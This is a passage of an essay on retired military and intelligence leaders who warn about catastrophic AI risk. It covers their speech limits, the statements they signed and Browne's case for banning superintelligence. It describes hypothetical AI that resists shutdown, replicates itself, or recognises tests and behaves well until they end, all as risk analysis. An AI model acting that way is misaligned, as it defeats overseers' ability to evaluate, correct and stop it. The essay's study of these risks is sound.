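# Retired military and intelligence leaders as voices on catastrophic AI risk

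## Who counts as a retired military or intelligence leader, and what are they warning about?

In recent years a few former military chiefs, defence ministers and heads of intelligence agencies have said publicly that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill vast numbers of people or escape human control. Public debate widened in 2023, when AI scientists and company heads signed the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. Several retired leaders went further in October 2025 by signing the Statement on Superintelligence from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit. It called for a prohibition on AI that significantly outperforms all humans at practically all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until such AI is shown to be safe and has public support.

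Few of these leaders claim technical knowledge of AI, but they have standing in a profession that values rank and experience. An officer who would dismiss a computer scientist's warning might listen to an admiral. Whether officers do listen depends partly on who these leaders are, what they are free to say and which danger they are warning about.

### Three careers

"Flag officer" is strictly a naval term, but it is convenient shorthand for admirals and generals of every grade. Four-star is the highest grade in normal use in the US forces. An officer who reaches it has usually spent more than thirty years in the profession, commanded at several levels and helped choose the officers who came after. Younger officers know that career firsthand.

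A defence minister, or in the United States a secretary of defense, exercises civilian control over the armed forces. Most are politicians rather than career officers, and listeners will remember which party they belonged to. James Mattis and Lloyd Austin are exceptions, because both retired as four-star generals before they ran the Pentagon.

Intelligence chiefs may come from the military, from intelligence careers or from neither. Michael Hayden, who led the Central Intelligence Agency, was an air force general, while Leon Panetta, who led it a few years later, came from Congress and the White House. Britain's Secret Intelligence Service usually chooses its chief from its own career staff. A military officer listening to a former intelligence chief may therefore not be hearing from a fellow officer.

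National security advisers, ambassadors and junior defence officials do not belong to any of the three groups. Some have given similar warnings, but their authority comes from the particular office they held.

### What a serving officer may say

A serving officer is a commissioned officer still in uniform, subject to orders, promotion boards and limits on public speech. In the United States, serving officers have reduced First Amendment rights to free speech. In *Parker v. Levy* (1974), the case of an army doctor who had urged soldiers to refuse service in Vietnam, the Supreme Court held that the military's need for obedience and discipline can justify restrictions that would be unconstitutional in civilian life. Article 88 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code of the armed forces, also makes it an offence, for commissioned officers only, to use contemptuous words against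 the president, Congress, the secretary of defense and certain other officials. According to the law and policy journal Just Security, Article 88 covers more than 200,000 active-duty officers.

None of this prohibits an officer from writing, without contempt for anybody, that a future AI system might escape its makers and kill millions. The practical limits are administrative. A Department of Defense instruction requires officers to submit academic work for review before releasing it publicly. Reviewers will clear the work if it discloses no classified or controlled information, does not jeopardise the department's interests and describes official policy accurately, even when the author disagrees with that policy. "Interests" can be interpreted broadly, but the instruction does allow dissent. Coursework that stays inside the institution needs no review, according to the department's guidance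 for students. A colonel can therefore explore an unusual subject with little legal risk at a war college, where the services educate their more senior officers.

Speaking in public has become harder for Pentagon staff, and an officer who wants to join a panel on AI catastrophe now needs approval. The Pentagon began vetting all external engagements in July 2025, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Its spokesman Sean Parnell said the aim was to avoid lending the department's name to events that run counter to the administration's values. An October 2025 memorandum, which Axios reviewed (*Hegseth*, 2025), also told staff to get approval before sharing any information with Congress.

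Promotion also affects what officers are willing to say. Boards of more senior officers decide who advances, based largely on written evaluations, and an officer they pass over repeatedly will usually have to leave. If officers believe that raising a subject will make them look unserious to the people who write those evaluations, they have reason to avoid it even if nobody forbids it. "Professional stigma" means this expected damage to reputation or career. The expectation can be strong even where no officer has ever suffered such damage.

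British officers face comparable constraints with a different legal basis. The King's Regulations and Ministry of Defence instructions require them to seek permission before they speak or write publicly about defence, and keep them out of party politics. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes damaging disclosures of defence and intelligence information a crime. The Human Rights Act 1998 protects free expression, but with exceptions for national security.

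### What retirement changes

American law distinguishes between officers who have retired and those who have only left the service. Members of the regular forces generally earn retired pay after twenty years of active duty. Those who leave sooner, as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did, become former officers, and the military no longer has authority over them. *Can DOD Limit Retirees' Speech?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, points out the odd result that a longer career could leave a person with less freedom to speak. Officers seldom reach flag rank in under twenty years, so nearly every former American general or admiral is legally a retiree.

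Military retirees have been subject to military law since 1861, when Congress created the first retired list. The Congressional Research Service counts roughly two million people now drawing retired pay. Federal appeal courts have consistently upheld military jurisdiction over retirees, according to the service's *Military Jurisdiction over Retired Servicemembers* (2023). They reason that the government can recall retirees to duty, that retired pay is partly a retainer for that availability, and that retirees may in some circumstances still wear the uniform and use their rank. In *United States v. Hooper* (1958), the Court of Military Appeals said that retirees "are not mere pensioners in any sense of the word". Critics reply that a retiree commands nobody, belongs to no unit and cannot sit on a court-martial panel, so disciplining one does little for order in the ranks. In *Contemptuous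 Speech* (2021), Krishnamurthy and Perez proposed reforms by legislators and judges to better balance retired officers' freedom with the security interests of the forces.

Before 2026, courts had hardly considered whether military jurisdiction also limits a retiree's right to speak. The test case concerns Mark Kelly, a senator and retired navy captain, whom Hegseth censured for saying that troops can refuse illegal orders. In February 2026, Judge Richard Leon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Kelly was likely to win on free-speech grounds and temporarily blocked the punishment. *Judge Preliminarily Blocks Military Disciplinary Measures Against Senator (and Retired Navy Captain)* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes his reasoning at length. Leon wrote that every earlier case limiting military speech involved active-duty members or speech on a base. He added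 that retirees live partly in the civilian community, and that their words cannot weaken obedience to orders as directly as a serving soldier's can.

The government appealed. In its brief, quoted by News From The States, it accepted that retired officers "may well have greater speech rights" than active-duty members in some respects, but denied that they have the same rights as civilians. At the hearing in May 2026, Judge Karen Henderson was the most sympathetic to the government. She stressed, as Reason (2026) reported, that a senator has a bully pulpit and that retired officers can still face court-martial. Judge Cornelia Pillard noted that there is no case law on retirees' speech rights. According to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*, Judge Florence Pan said the panel would probably not decide what test applies to retirees. The extent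 of their speech rights could therefore remain unsettled even if Kelly wins.

A retired admiral who warns about superintelligence is in a very different position from Kelly, because the warning concerns no order and need not criticise any official. Such a warning is more like ordinary lobbying by retired officers. In July 2025, for example, sixteen retired four-star generals, including six former chiefs of staff, wrote to Congress to save a radar aircraft from cancellation and ask for more F-35 fighters. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites that letter as the kind of advocacy that a ruling against Kelly could put at risk. Christopher Burne, a retired general who was once the air force's chief lawyer, told the magazine that pursuing Kelly could have a "chilling effect" on other retirees. States United's *Kelly v. Hegseth* describes a brief in which 41 former military leaders raised the same worry.

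In the Kelly case, Leon protected retirees' speech partly because he thought it has a weaker effect on the serving force, while the government wanted to restrict it because it feared a stronger one. Anyone who hopes retired leaders will change what serving officers feel able to discuss is closer to the government's view of how strong that effect is.

Other ties continue after retirement. Retired members who write about defence still go through prepublication review, and the Department of Defense's *Directive-type Memorandum 24-005* (2024) deals specifically with private works by current and former personnel. Some retired leaders keep a security clearance because an employer or a government board sponsors it, and they lose access to secrets if the sponsorship ends. Some sit on official advisory boards or on the boards of defence and technology companies. Others teach at war colleges or mentor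 in exercises, where they meet serving colonels several times a year. These ties give a retired leader fresher knowledge and a direct audience, but also something to lose.

Former defense secretaries and intelligence chiefs who never earned a military pension are not subject to the military code, though secrecy agreements bind them for life. In Britain, retired officers are generally no longer subject to service discipline unless the forces recall them. The Official Secrets Act still applies, and for up to two years after leaving their posts, senior officers and ministers must seek advice before taking outside jobs. Former defence secretaries and chiefs of the defence staff often receive seats in the House of Lords, where they may go on questioning ministers about defence for decades.

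### What the warnings are about

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most mental work. Superintelligence is AI that significantly outperforms all humans at nearly all mental tasks. An AGI could do a staff officer's job, while a superintelligence could plan better than the whole staff. Researchers disagree about where the boundaries lie and how to test for them. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot stop or correct them. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes millions of deaths or more, up to human extinction, through misuse, accident or loss of control.

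Speakers and headline writers often run four different dangers together under the word "risk".

Misuse by an enemy is the risk most familiar to soldiers. A hostile state or terrorist group might use AI to design a pathogen or shut down a power grid. The system does what its user wants, and the user intends the harm. The usual responses are deterrence, defence and keeping the technology from enemies.

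A military AI system can cause harm by accident if it identifies the wrong target or behaves unpredictably in conditions its designers did not foresee. An older automated system contributed to this kind of error in March 2003, when an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew, after the system classified the aircraft as a missile. Most such errors would kill too few people to count as a catastrophe, but one at the wrong moment could start or widen a war.

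AI in nuclear command could cause a catastrophe more directly, even if the software is not very advanced. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. The worry is that AI which filters warnings or recommends responses will leave an officer in his position with less time, or less confidence, to disagree.

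Loss of control of a general AI system is the risk least like anything in military experience. In this scenario, a highly capable AI pursues ends that nobody intended and resists correction or shutdown. There is no enemy, at least at the start, and the system need not be a weapon or belong to an armed force. It might be running in a company's data centre, which is one reason a defence ministry could regard the problem as somebody else's responsibility.

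The dangers overlap. A race between rival states could push both to deploy systems they do not understand, and an AI beyond human control would be more dangerous with access to weapons. But some of the dangers are probably more respectable subjects for an officer than others. The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012, and the United States, Britain and France have committed to human control over nuclear decisions. Raising concerns about a misfiring drone is part of a serving officer's job, but concerns about superintelligence may sound like science fiction. It therefore matters a good deal which of the four dangers a retired general means when warning of "AI catastrophe".

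### The claim, and what would show it to be false

The hopeful view of these warnings is that when a retired leader warns of catastrophic AI risk, serving officers expect less professional stigma for raising the subject, and that this drop is larger than an academic's warning would produce. The second part of the claim describes a messenger effect, in which an audience receives a message differently because of who delivers it.

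The claim can be true only if there is a stigma to remove. If officers already discuss loss of control without embarrassment, or keep quiet only because they are busy or think it is not their job, a retired admiral cannot make the subject safer for them. Serving officers must also see the warnings, which is far from certain when they appear in an open letter or a newspaper column.

The effect then has to be on how officers expect others to react if they raise the risk, and belief is a poor measure of that. An officer may hear a retired general and remain unconvinced that AI could kill millions, yet conclude that one can now bring it up at a war college seminar without looking foolish. Another may be persuaded and still say nothing. A direct test would give serving officers an identically worded warning, attributed to a retired four-star officer for some and a professor for others, and ask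 how colleagues and superiors would react if they raised it. If the wording differed, a general's remarks on nuclear command might seem more effective than a professor's on superintelligence only because the topic was easier to accept.

Outside an experiment, the evidence would be a change in officers' conduct, such as writing about loss of control in war college papers and professional journals, including it in exercises, or raising it unprompted in testimony. The timing of the change would have to fit the warnings better than it fits advances in AI, which also give officers reasons to talk. The claim would fail if a warning worked as well under the professor's name as under the general's, or if the general's name helped only with discussing misuse and battlefield error. It would also fail if officers came to see the retired leader as a crank, which could make the subject harder to raise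 than before.

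## Which of them have warned of AI catastrophe, and what did they argue?

Very few retired military and intelligence leaders have warned of AI catastrophe. Four prominent public statements on catastrophic AI risk appeared between May 2023 and October 2025. Their known signatories include one retired flag officer, Admiral Mike Mullen of the United States, and one politician best known as a defence secretary, Des Browne of Britain. Two South American former defence ministers also signed, but under later titles. No former head of an intelligence agency seems to have signed any of the four. Only Browne has published an argument of any length.

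### From a global priority to a prohibition

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* came first, on 30 May 2023. The Center, a non-profit in San Francisco, asked people to endorse a single sentence saying that the world should make it "a global priority" to reduce the danger of AI causing human extinction, as it should with nuclear war and pandemics. It asked for no particular policy. The Center explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to open up discussion by making it common knowledge how many experts were worried. Experts who privately agreed would then also know that others did. A researcher who had kept quiet for fear of looking foolish could now point to the signatures of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and of the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

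The Center for AI Safety's list seems to contain nobody who was a flag officer, a defence minister or an intelligence chief. The security specialists it features near the top come from arms control. Christine Parthemore runs a centre on strategic weapons at the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, and Angela Kane was the United Nations' High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. The longer list has hundreds of names, including three former officials with closer ties to defence. Andy Weber was the US assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes, Mark Beall directed AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon, and Roberto Baldoni headed Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency.

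In February 2024 The Elders (2024), a group of former statesmen and stateswomen that Nelson Mandela founded, joined the Future of Life Institute in an open letter to world leaders. *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership*, which has 2,672 signatures, lists AI as one of four threats, alongside climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons. The signatories were cautious about AI, writing that "we do not yet know how significant the emerging risks" from it will be. They asked governments to start building the global governance that would make AI "a force for good, not a runaway risk".

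Two people who signed the letter, Juan Manuel Santos and María Fernanda Espinosa, are former defence ministers. Santos held the post in Colombia from 2006 to 2009, during the war against the FARC guerrillas, and Espinosa held it in Ecuador from 2012 to 2014. Santos signed as a former president of Colombia, and Espinosa as a former president of the UN General Assembly and former foreign minister of Ecuador, so a serving officer would have to know their careers to recognise them as former defence leaders. Nothing in the letter draws on the experience of running armed forces.

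Santos signed again in September 2025, when two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) at the UN General Assembly. Its signatories urge governments to agree on international limits for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers endorse no specific limit, but several of their examples concern military matters. Governments could agree never to delegate nuclear launch authority to AI, use lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, or develop a system that people cannot immediately shut down after losing control of it. The featured signatories nonetheless include no flag officer or intelligence chief. The closest is Ahmet Üzümcü, former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, who called preventing serious and potentially irreversible damage from AI a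 "vital common interest".

A month later, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence. Fortune (2025) covered the launch that day, and the Institute's newsletter for the month, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, gives the same date. However, one copy of the press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, is dated 27 March 2026, and the Institute's index of open letters gives 22 September 2025.

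The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and controllably, and there is "strong public buy-in". This goes much further than the one-sentence statement of 2023. A government could treat extinction risk as a global priority and still pay for research into more powerful AI, but it could not accept a ban on superintelligence and fund a project to build it. Because the ban covers development as well as use, it would apply even to a military laboratory that did not intend to use its system. The condition about public support is unusual in defence planning, since governments rarely wait for public consent before they develop a weapon.

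The Institute has not been consistent about what it wants to prohibit. The statement's page describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but in the press release Hardin lowers the threshold to "most cognitive tasks". The difference would matter to anyone drafting or enforcing a ban, because a system might reach the lower threshold years before the higher one.

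Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban* reported that more than 800 public figures had signed at launch, while Fortune reported more than 1,000. Almost 65,000 people had signed by the end of October, and the Future of Life Institute has since counted 134,015 signatures. The table lists the retired leaders and other former officials in related fields whose signatures are public.

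| Statement | Flag officers | Former defence ministers | Former intelligence chiefs | Other former officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | None | None | None | Weber, Beall, Baldoni, Kane |
| The Elders, February 2024 | None | Santos and Espinosa, under other titles | None | Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | None | Santos, under another title | None | Üzümcü |
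| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Mullen (admiral, four-star) | Browne | None | Susan Rice, Jon Wolfsthal, Beall |

The more than 134,000 names very probably include some retired officers whom nobody has singled out, but they matter little as messengers because a serving officer is unlikely to come across them. The Institute, like the Center before it, wanted to create common knowledge of who is worried, but a public list also shows who has not signed. An officer who read all four lists would find one former American chief and apparently no retired general from any country.

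### Mullen signed without giving a reason

Mullen was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff from 2007 to 2011, under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. He joined the navy during the Vietnam War and led it before becoming chairman. The chairman is the highest-ranking officer in the US forces and the president's principal military adviser, so if rank alone makes a warning respectable, no American officer could give a much more respectable one.

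In the press release, Hardin names Mullen, with his full rank, as an example of the national security figures who signed. The release quotes thirteen people, but not Mullen, and he appears never to have publicly explained why he signed. The Future of Life Institute grouped him in its newsletter with other "political/media figures", including the broadcasters Glenn Beck and Steve Bannon. Engadget referred to "former military leaders" but named only Mullen.

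The statement's introduction lists economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, lost control, national security risks and possible extinction, and Mullen could have signed because of any of them. He may think that a superintelligence could escape its makers' control. He may be more worried that a race to build one would lead to war between nuclear powers, or he may simply believe that the public should have a say.

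Signatories disagree about what the proposal calls for. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in the press release that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Browne describes it as a call to prohibit superintelligence and wants governments to do so. Mullen, who has worked on defence innovation in retirement, could hold either view.

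Mullen's signature is still of some use to a serving officer. If a colleague says that only cranks worry about superintelligence, the officer can answer that a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs has called for a prohibition on it. But a sceptical superior will ask what exactly Mullen fears and what the armed forces should do about it, and Mullen has not said.

Mullen may also have signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which a coalition of unions, religious groups and AI campaigners released in March 2026. The Mainstream (2026) named him, with Bannon and Rice, among the declaration's supporters. This signature is less certain than his first, because Rice is third on the declaration's own list of individual endorsers, while Mullen is not among the prominent names near the top. The declaration repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence and adds more specific demands, including an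 off-switch on powerful systems and a ban on designs that would let an AI replicate itself, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. If Mullen did sign it, that would suggest his first signature was more than a passing favour to an organiser.

### Rice, Wolfsthal and Beall

Three former American officials who signed in October 2025 never commanded forces, ran the Pentagon or led an intelligence agency. One of them, Susan Rice, was Obama's national security adviser and before that ambassador to the United Nations. As national security adviser, she brought together the views of the Pentagon, the State Department and the intelligence agencies for the president, so she has seen more secret assessments than most generals. The press release quotes neither her nor Mullen.

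Jon Wolfsthal was a special assistant to the president and senior director on the National Security Council staff under Obama. Hardin quotes him as saying that AI could become "smarter, faster, stronger and just as lethal as humanity". He argued that it "must not be unleashed" until developers and their funders know that it cannot escape human control. This puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that they can control a system before anyone else has to prove it dangerous.

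Wolfsthal's demand differs slightly from the statement he signed. He speaks of AGI, so his condition would apply before a system became superintelligent. But he objects to unleashing it, so on a literal reading a company could build such a system and study it in isolation, which a ban on development would forbid. He also rejects the idea of a struggle between "so called doomers and optimists". That may be his most useful point for a serving officer, who could raise the subject in Wolfsthal's terms without joining either camp.

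Beall bases his argument on what people closer to the technology say and do. When researchers warn of extinction and technology leaders build "doomsday bunkers", he says in the same release, "prudence demands we listen". He adds that superintelligence without proper safeguards would be "power without moral restraint". He doesn't explain how a catastrophe would happen, and the bunkers are weak evidence, since rich people also build them against pandemics and civil unrest. His career carries more weight than the quotation, because he worked on AI policy inside the Pentagon and signed a statement of this kind in 2023, before any retired chief had.

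### Support since the launch

The organisers do not seem to have publicised any more flag officers or intelligence chiefs from any country in 2026. Outside the United States and Britain, Santos and Espinosa are still the clearest examples of former defence ministers who have signed anything, and their 2024 letter was the mildest of the four.

Support has grown in the British Parliament instead. The campaign group ControlAI asks members of both houses to back a short statement in favour of binding rules for the most powerful AI. The statement had more than 100 supporters in December 2025 and more than 125 by July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists Browne among its backers, and City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* named him as one of the campaign's leaders. The campaigners argued that superintelligent AI could become "the most perilous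 technological development since nuclear weapons". Most of these supporters are legislators with no special military standing.

### Browne compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons

Browne was Britain's defence secretary from 2006 to 2008, during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. He is a lawyer and Labour politician who never served as an officer, and he has spent much of his later career on nuclear disarmament. In 2026, as he retired from the House of Lords, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) published his guest commentary, *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, noting that the views were his own. RUSI is a London think tank with close ties to the armed forces. Officers and defence officials read its work, but few of them are likely to study a press release about superintelligence.

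Browne begins by saying that in office he believed nuclear war was the most dangerous threat facing humanity, partly because of what he had learned in confidence about the destruction it would cause. He now considers superintelligence a threat "analogous in scale", and a little later he calls it greater than the one the world faced in 1945.

"Scale" here can only mean the size of the worst outcome, not its likelihood. The evidence about likelihood is very different for nuclear weapons and superintelligence. Thousands of nuclear weapons exist, two have destroyed cities, and historians have documented many false alarms, but nobody has built a superintelligence. Browne's nuclear experience makes him a good judge of how bad a catastrophe would have to be to deserve the comparison, but he has to rely on others to estimate how likely one is.

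He then turns to the Trinity test of July 1945, the first explosion of a nuclear device. Some of the Manhattan Project's scientists had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere in a runaway reaction and destroy the planet. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Browne argues that today's AI scientists, by contrast, report that they have not shown the risk to be negligible and see no technical means of controlling systems more intelligent than people.

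Physicists could work out whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere because they understood the process. Nitrogen nuclei would have had to fuse fast enough to replace the energy that the hot gas lost as radiation, and even on pessimistic assumptions they would not. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a system far more capable than its makers would behave, so nobody can show that the risk is tiny or calculate that it is large. Knowing of no way to control such a system does not establish that it will probably kill us.

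The Trinity story therefore supports an estimate less well than it supports the rule that people who might destroy the world should do the calculation first, and should stop if they cannot do it. Later nuclear history suggests even that rule may not be cautious enough. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected about six megatons and got fifteen, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. The fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

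An AI developer could object that Trinity was a single irreversible event, whereas companies build AI in steps and can test each model before training the next. Browne does not discuss this objection. His best reply would be that success with weaker systems may be weak evidence about a stronger one, particularly if the stronger system can recognise a test and behave well until it ends. Officers may readily accept this, since enemies also hide what they can do. The objection is still serious, because gradual testing is how engineers have made most other dangerous machines safer.

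Browne next distinguishes between an instrument and an agent, which may be the most useful part of the commentary for a military reader. A nuclear weapon, he writes, "cannot improve itself, replicate itself, or resist being shut down". A superintelligent system could do all three and would be a threat actor in its own right. Building one would mean creating the most powerful weapon ever made and giving it control of itself.

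Deterrence depends on this distinction. A government can deter a missile attack because people control the missile, and those people have cities and families to lose. If the weapon itself made the decisions, a threat of retaliation might not deter it. Arms control also depends on weapons staying where their owners put them, so that inspectors can count them.

But a system that can resist shutdown may not be inclined to. A very capable agent would still be safe if it reliably accepted correction. Browne's conclusion therefore also depends on the premise that developers cannot make a superintelligence reliably accept correction, and he again relies on the scientists for that. The word "weapon" may also mislead, because it makes the danger sound familiar to officers, when a private company would probably build such a system for commercial use, outside any military chain of command.

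Finally, Browne writes that in the eighty years since Trinity, the world has avoided nuclear disaster through a mixture of statecraft, good fortune and sometimes very narrow margins, even though people were in command of the weapons throughout. The false alarm of 1983 supports his reading over the more optimistic one, that institutions learn to manage terrible technologies. Stanislav Petrov could disbelieve the Soviet warning system because it only gave him a warning. If the system had acted by itself, no one would have had time to catch the error before it responded.

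### What a former defence secretary adds

Each step of this argument depends on the technical premise that nobody knows how to control AI more intelligent than people. Browne has no direct knowledge of this, and relies on Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies. He says the company heads have often acknowledged the risk but now prefer to "cloud the issue" in the hope of avoiding regulation. Part of this is documented, since Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the sentence about extinction in 2023.

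Official bodies have also treated loss of control as a real possibility. Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* cites a December 2025 report in which Britain's AI Security Institute described a worst case of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". It also cites the latest International AI Safety Report, which warned of AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Browne is more confident than these reports, which describe what might happen. Some eminent scientists reject the danger. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI will wipe out humanity, but Browne does not mention him. The commentary offers no new technical evidence to an officer whom Hinton has failed to persuade.

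It is also unclear how independent Browne's view is. ControlAI began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes staff briefing members one at a time about extinction risk and asking them to publicly support binding regulation. By May 2026 the group reported 125 signatories to its statement, which warns that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". Browne writes in the RUSI commentary that it "would compromise the UK's sovereignty and national security". Politicians often borrow a campaign's language, and nothing suggests that anybody wrote the commentary for him. But if his concern came from the same scientists through ControlAI's campaign, his warning is not independent of theirs as evidence.

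The best reply is that Browne does not need technical expertise to make his argument. Defence secretaries rely on experts to calculate blast effects and assess raw intelligence. They judge how far to trust those experts and decide what the country should do before anyone is certain. Browne is making this kind of judgement when he writes that political leaders have a duty to listen when the scientists who build a technology warn that it threatens human existence. He has held one of the few jobs in which a person must make such decisions about nuclear weapons, so he can compare their dangers with those of AI as someone who was once responsible for them, which a computer scientist cannot do.

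This reply seems largely right, but it means that Browne's authority supports only his views on who should bear the burden of proof and how much risk a government may accept, not any particular probability of disaster. Browne was also a civilian minister, so officers who respect his judgement on nuclear policy may still think he knows no more than they do about how a machine could defeat an army.

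Browne's motives, at least, are hard to fault. He was leaving Parliament when he wrote and had no election ahead of him, and his long work on nuclear disarmament makes it less likely that he was merely lending his name to a fashionable cause. A critic might say that someone who has spent decades on that work will tend to see the next great danger as similar to nuclear weapons.

### Should Britain prohibit it first?

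Browne wants the British government to ban the development of superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states that would agree to ban it everywhere. He argues that Britain is well placed to lead because it held the first AI safety summit in 2023 and set up the first national AI safety institute. That institute, now the AI Security Institute, studies companies' models only with their consent. He writes that it could not defend the country if someone in Britain or abroad built a superintelligent system.

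A British ban would have some practical effect, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But DeepMind's American parent could move the work abroad, and a British law would not apply to companies in California or China. If the danger is global, a national ban would do little to protect Britain directly, and its value would be in persuading other countries to follow.

Browne took a different approach to nuclear weapons. As defence secretary in March 2007, he supported the House of Commons vote to begin replacing the submarines that carry Britain's Trident missiles. At the time he thought the nuclear powers should disarm together. Trident's supporters believe that nuclear weapons protect the country that owns them, but Browne sees no such benefit in superintelligence. He argues in the commentary that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control and that would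 strip every government of its sovereignty. If he is right, Britain would give up nothing of value by going first.

That reasoning holds only for governments that accept the technical premise. A government that thinks it could control a superintelligence would see a chance to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals and fear that one of them might get there first. Even leaders who doubted that control was possible might keep building if they thought their competitors disagreed. Browne says that all governments should "in principle" be able to agree on a prohibition, but they will see the shared interest he describes only after the scientific dispute is settled or something goes badly wrong.

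He also does not define the point at which an ordinary AI project would fall under a ban on developing superintelligence, or explain how inspectors would detect a secret project. The wider British campaign has gone a little further. In a Lords debate in January 2026, which Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) reproduces, one speaker listed ControlAI's proposals, including a ban on deliberate development of superintelligence, prohibitions on particular dangerous capabilities, and a duty to demonstrate safety before deployment. A capability that evaluators can test for is easier to write into law than superintelligence itself, though evaluators might discover it only after a company had built the system.

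The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* point to the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which middle powers and campaigners brought about even though the largest military powers refused to join. This precedent gives Browne's argument only limited support, because a country that clears its mines makes its own farmers safer whatever other governments do. A treaty against superintelligence that left out the United States or China would not protect its members in this way, since one uncontrolled system anywhere could endanger them all.

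## What do other former commanders and intelligence chiefs say about AI?

Mullen and Browne are unusual, because most of the other retired leaders who have spoken prominently about AI worry about hacking, nuclear error, abuse of government power or defeat by China. They want limits on particular uses, or faster adoption by their own side. Richard Moore, a former chief of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), has come closest to the Statement on Superintelligence by asking for AI development to slow down, but his concern is hacking. All of them chose to give interviews, write articles or sign letters, so they may not represent the much larger number who have kept quiet.

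### Danzig expects accidents

Richard Danzig was secretary of the US Navy under Bill Clinton, a civilian post below the secretary of defense. He wrote *Technology Roulette* (2018) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In it, he asked what happens when many militaries pursue powerful technologies at once, namely AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems.

Danzig accepts that American forces have good reasons to want better technology than any possible enemy, but he argues that "superiority is not synonymous with security". Superior weapons protect a country largely by deterring attacks, and deterrence can't prevent accidents.

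He then argues that the pursuit of superiority makes accidents more likely. New inventions nearly always spread quickly, so American advances reach countries that probably have lower, less well-funded safety standards. As more militaries field complex systems that few people understand, those systems also interact more often. Suppose two rivals each let software respond to network intrusions within seconds. One program could misclassify the other's defensive move as an attack, and both could escalate before an officer on either side noticed. Danzig thinks that keeping a human in the loop, the usual reassurance, offers little benefit, and less as time goes on.

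Danzig concludes that the American security establishment "will lose control of what it creates", more than once and in more than one way. He uses the phrase broadly, to cover accidents, sabotage and unexpected behaviour in complex systems. It would include a laboratory leak, so it covers much more than an AI that resists shutdown. Officers will probably find this broader version easier to accept, because every service already investigates crashes and misfires.

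Danzig wants the armed forces to shift some of their effort from preparing for enemies to preparing for accidents. He also wants designers to plan for failure and recovery from the start, since the insecurity of today's digital networks shows how hard it is to regain control once everybody depends on a technology. His most demanding proposal is that the United States help its opponents avoid accidents through agreed reporting systems, shared controls, common contingency plans and treaties, because a pathogen or computer virus that a rival releases by mistake may spread beyond that rival's borders.

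Danzig admits that nobody can reliably estimate these risks. He therefore cannot show that the extra accidents outweigh the protection that superiority gives, so his argument supports spending more on safety rather than giving up the competition. Browne starts from a similar uncertainty about superintelligence and concludes that governments should ban it. They probably differ because they are thinking of different failures. Danzig's remedies assume that people will survive a failure and learn from it, but that may not be possible if a superintelligence is beyond human control.

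When CNAS launched the report in June 2018, Danzig shared the panel with James Cartwright, a retired Marine general and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and with officials from two government research agencies. Their participation suggests that loss of control, in Danzig's sense, was already a respectable subject in Washington seven years before Mullen signed the Statement on Superintelligence, though it doesn't mean that Cartwright agreed with Danzig.

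### Shanahan makes an exception for nuclear weapons

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which was responsible for spreading AI through the armed forces. In 2019, while still serving, he told an audience at Georgetown University that they would find "no stronger proponent" of military AI. He hesitated about only one use, nuclear command and control, according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019).

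Six years later, Shanahan (2025) argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that keeping AI away from the launch decision is not enough. He welcomed the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising a nuclear launch, but worried that a human could make the decision based on information that AI had distorted.

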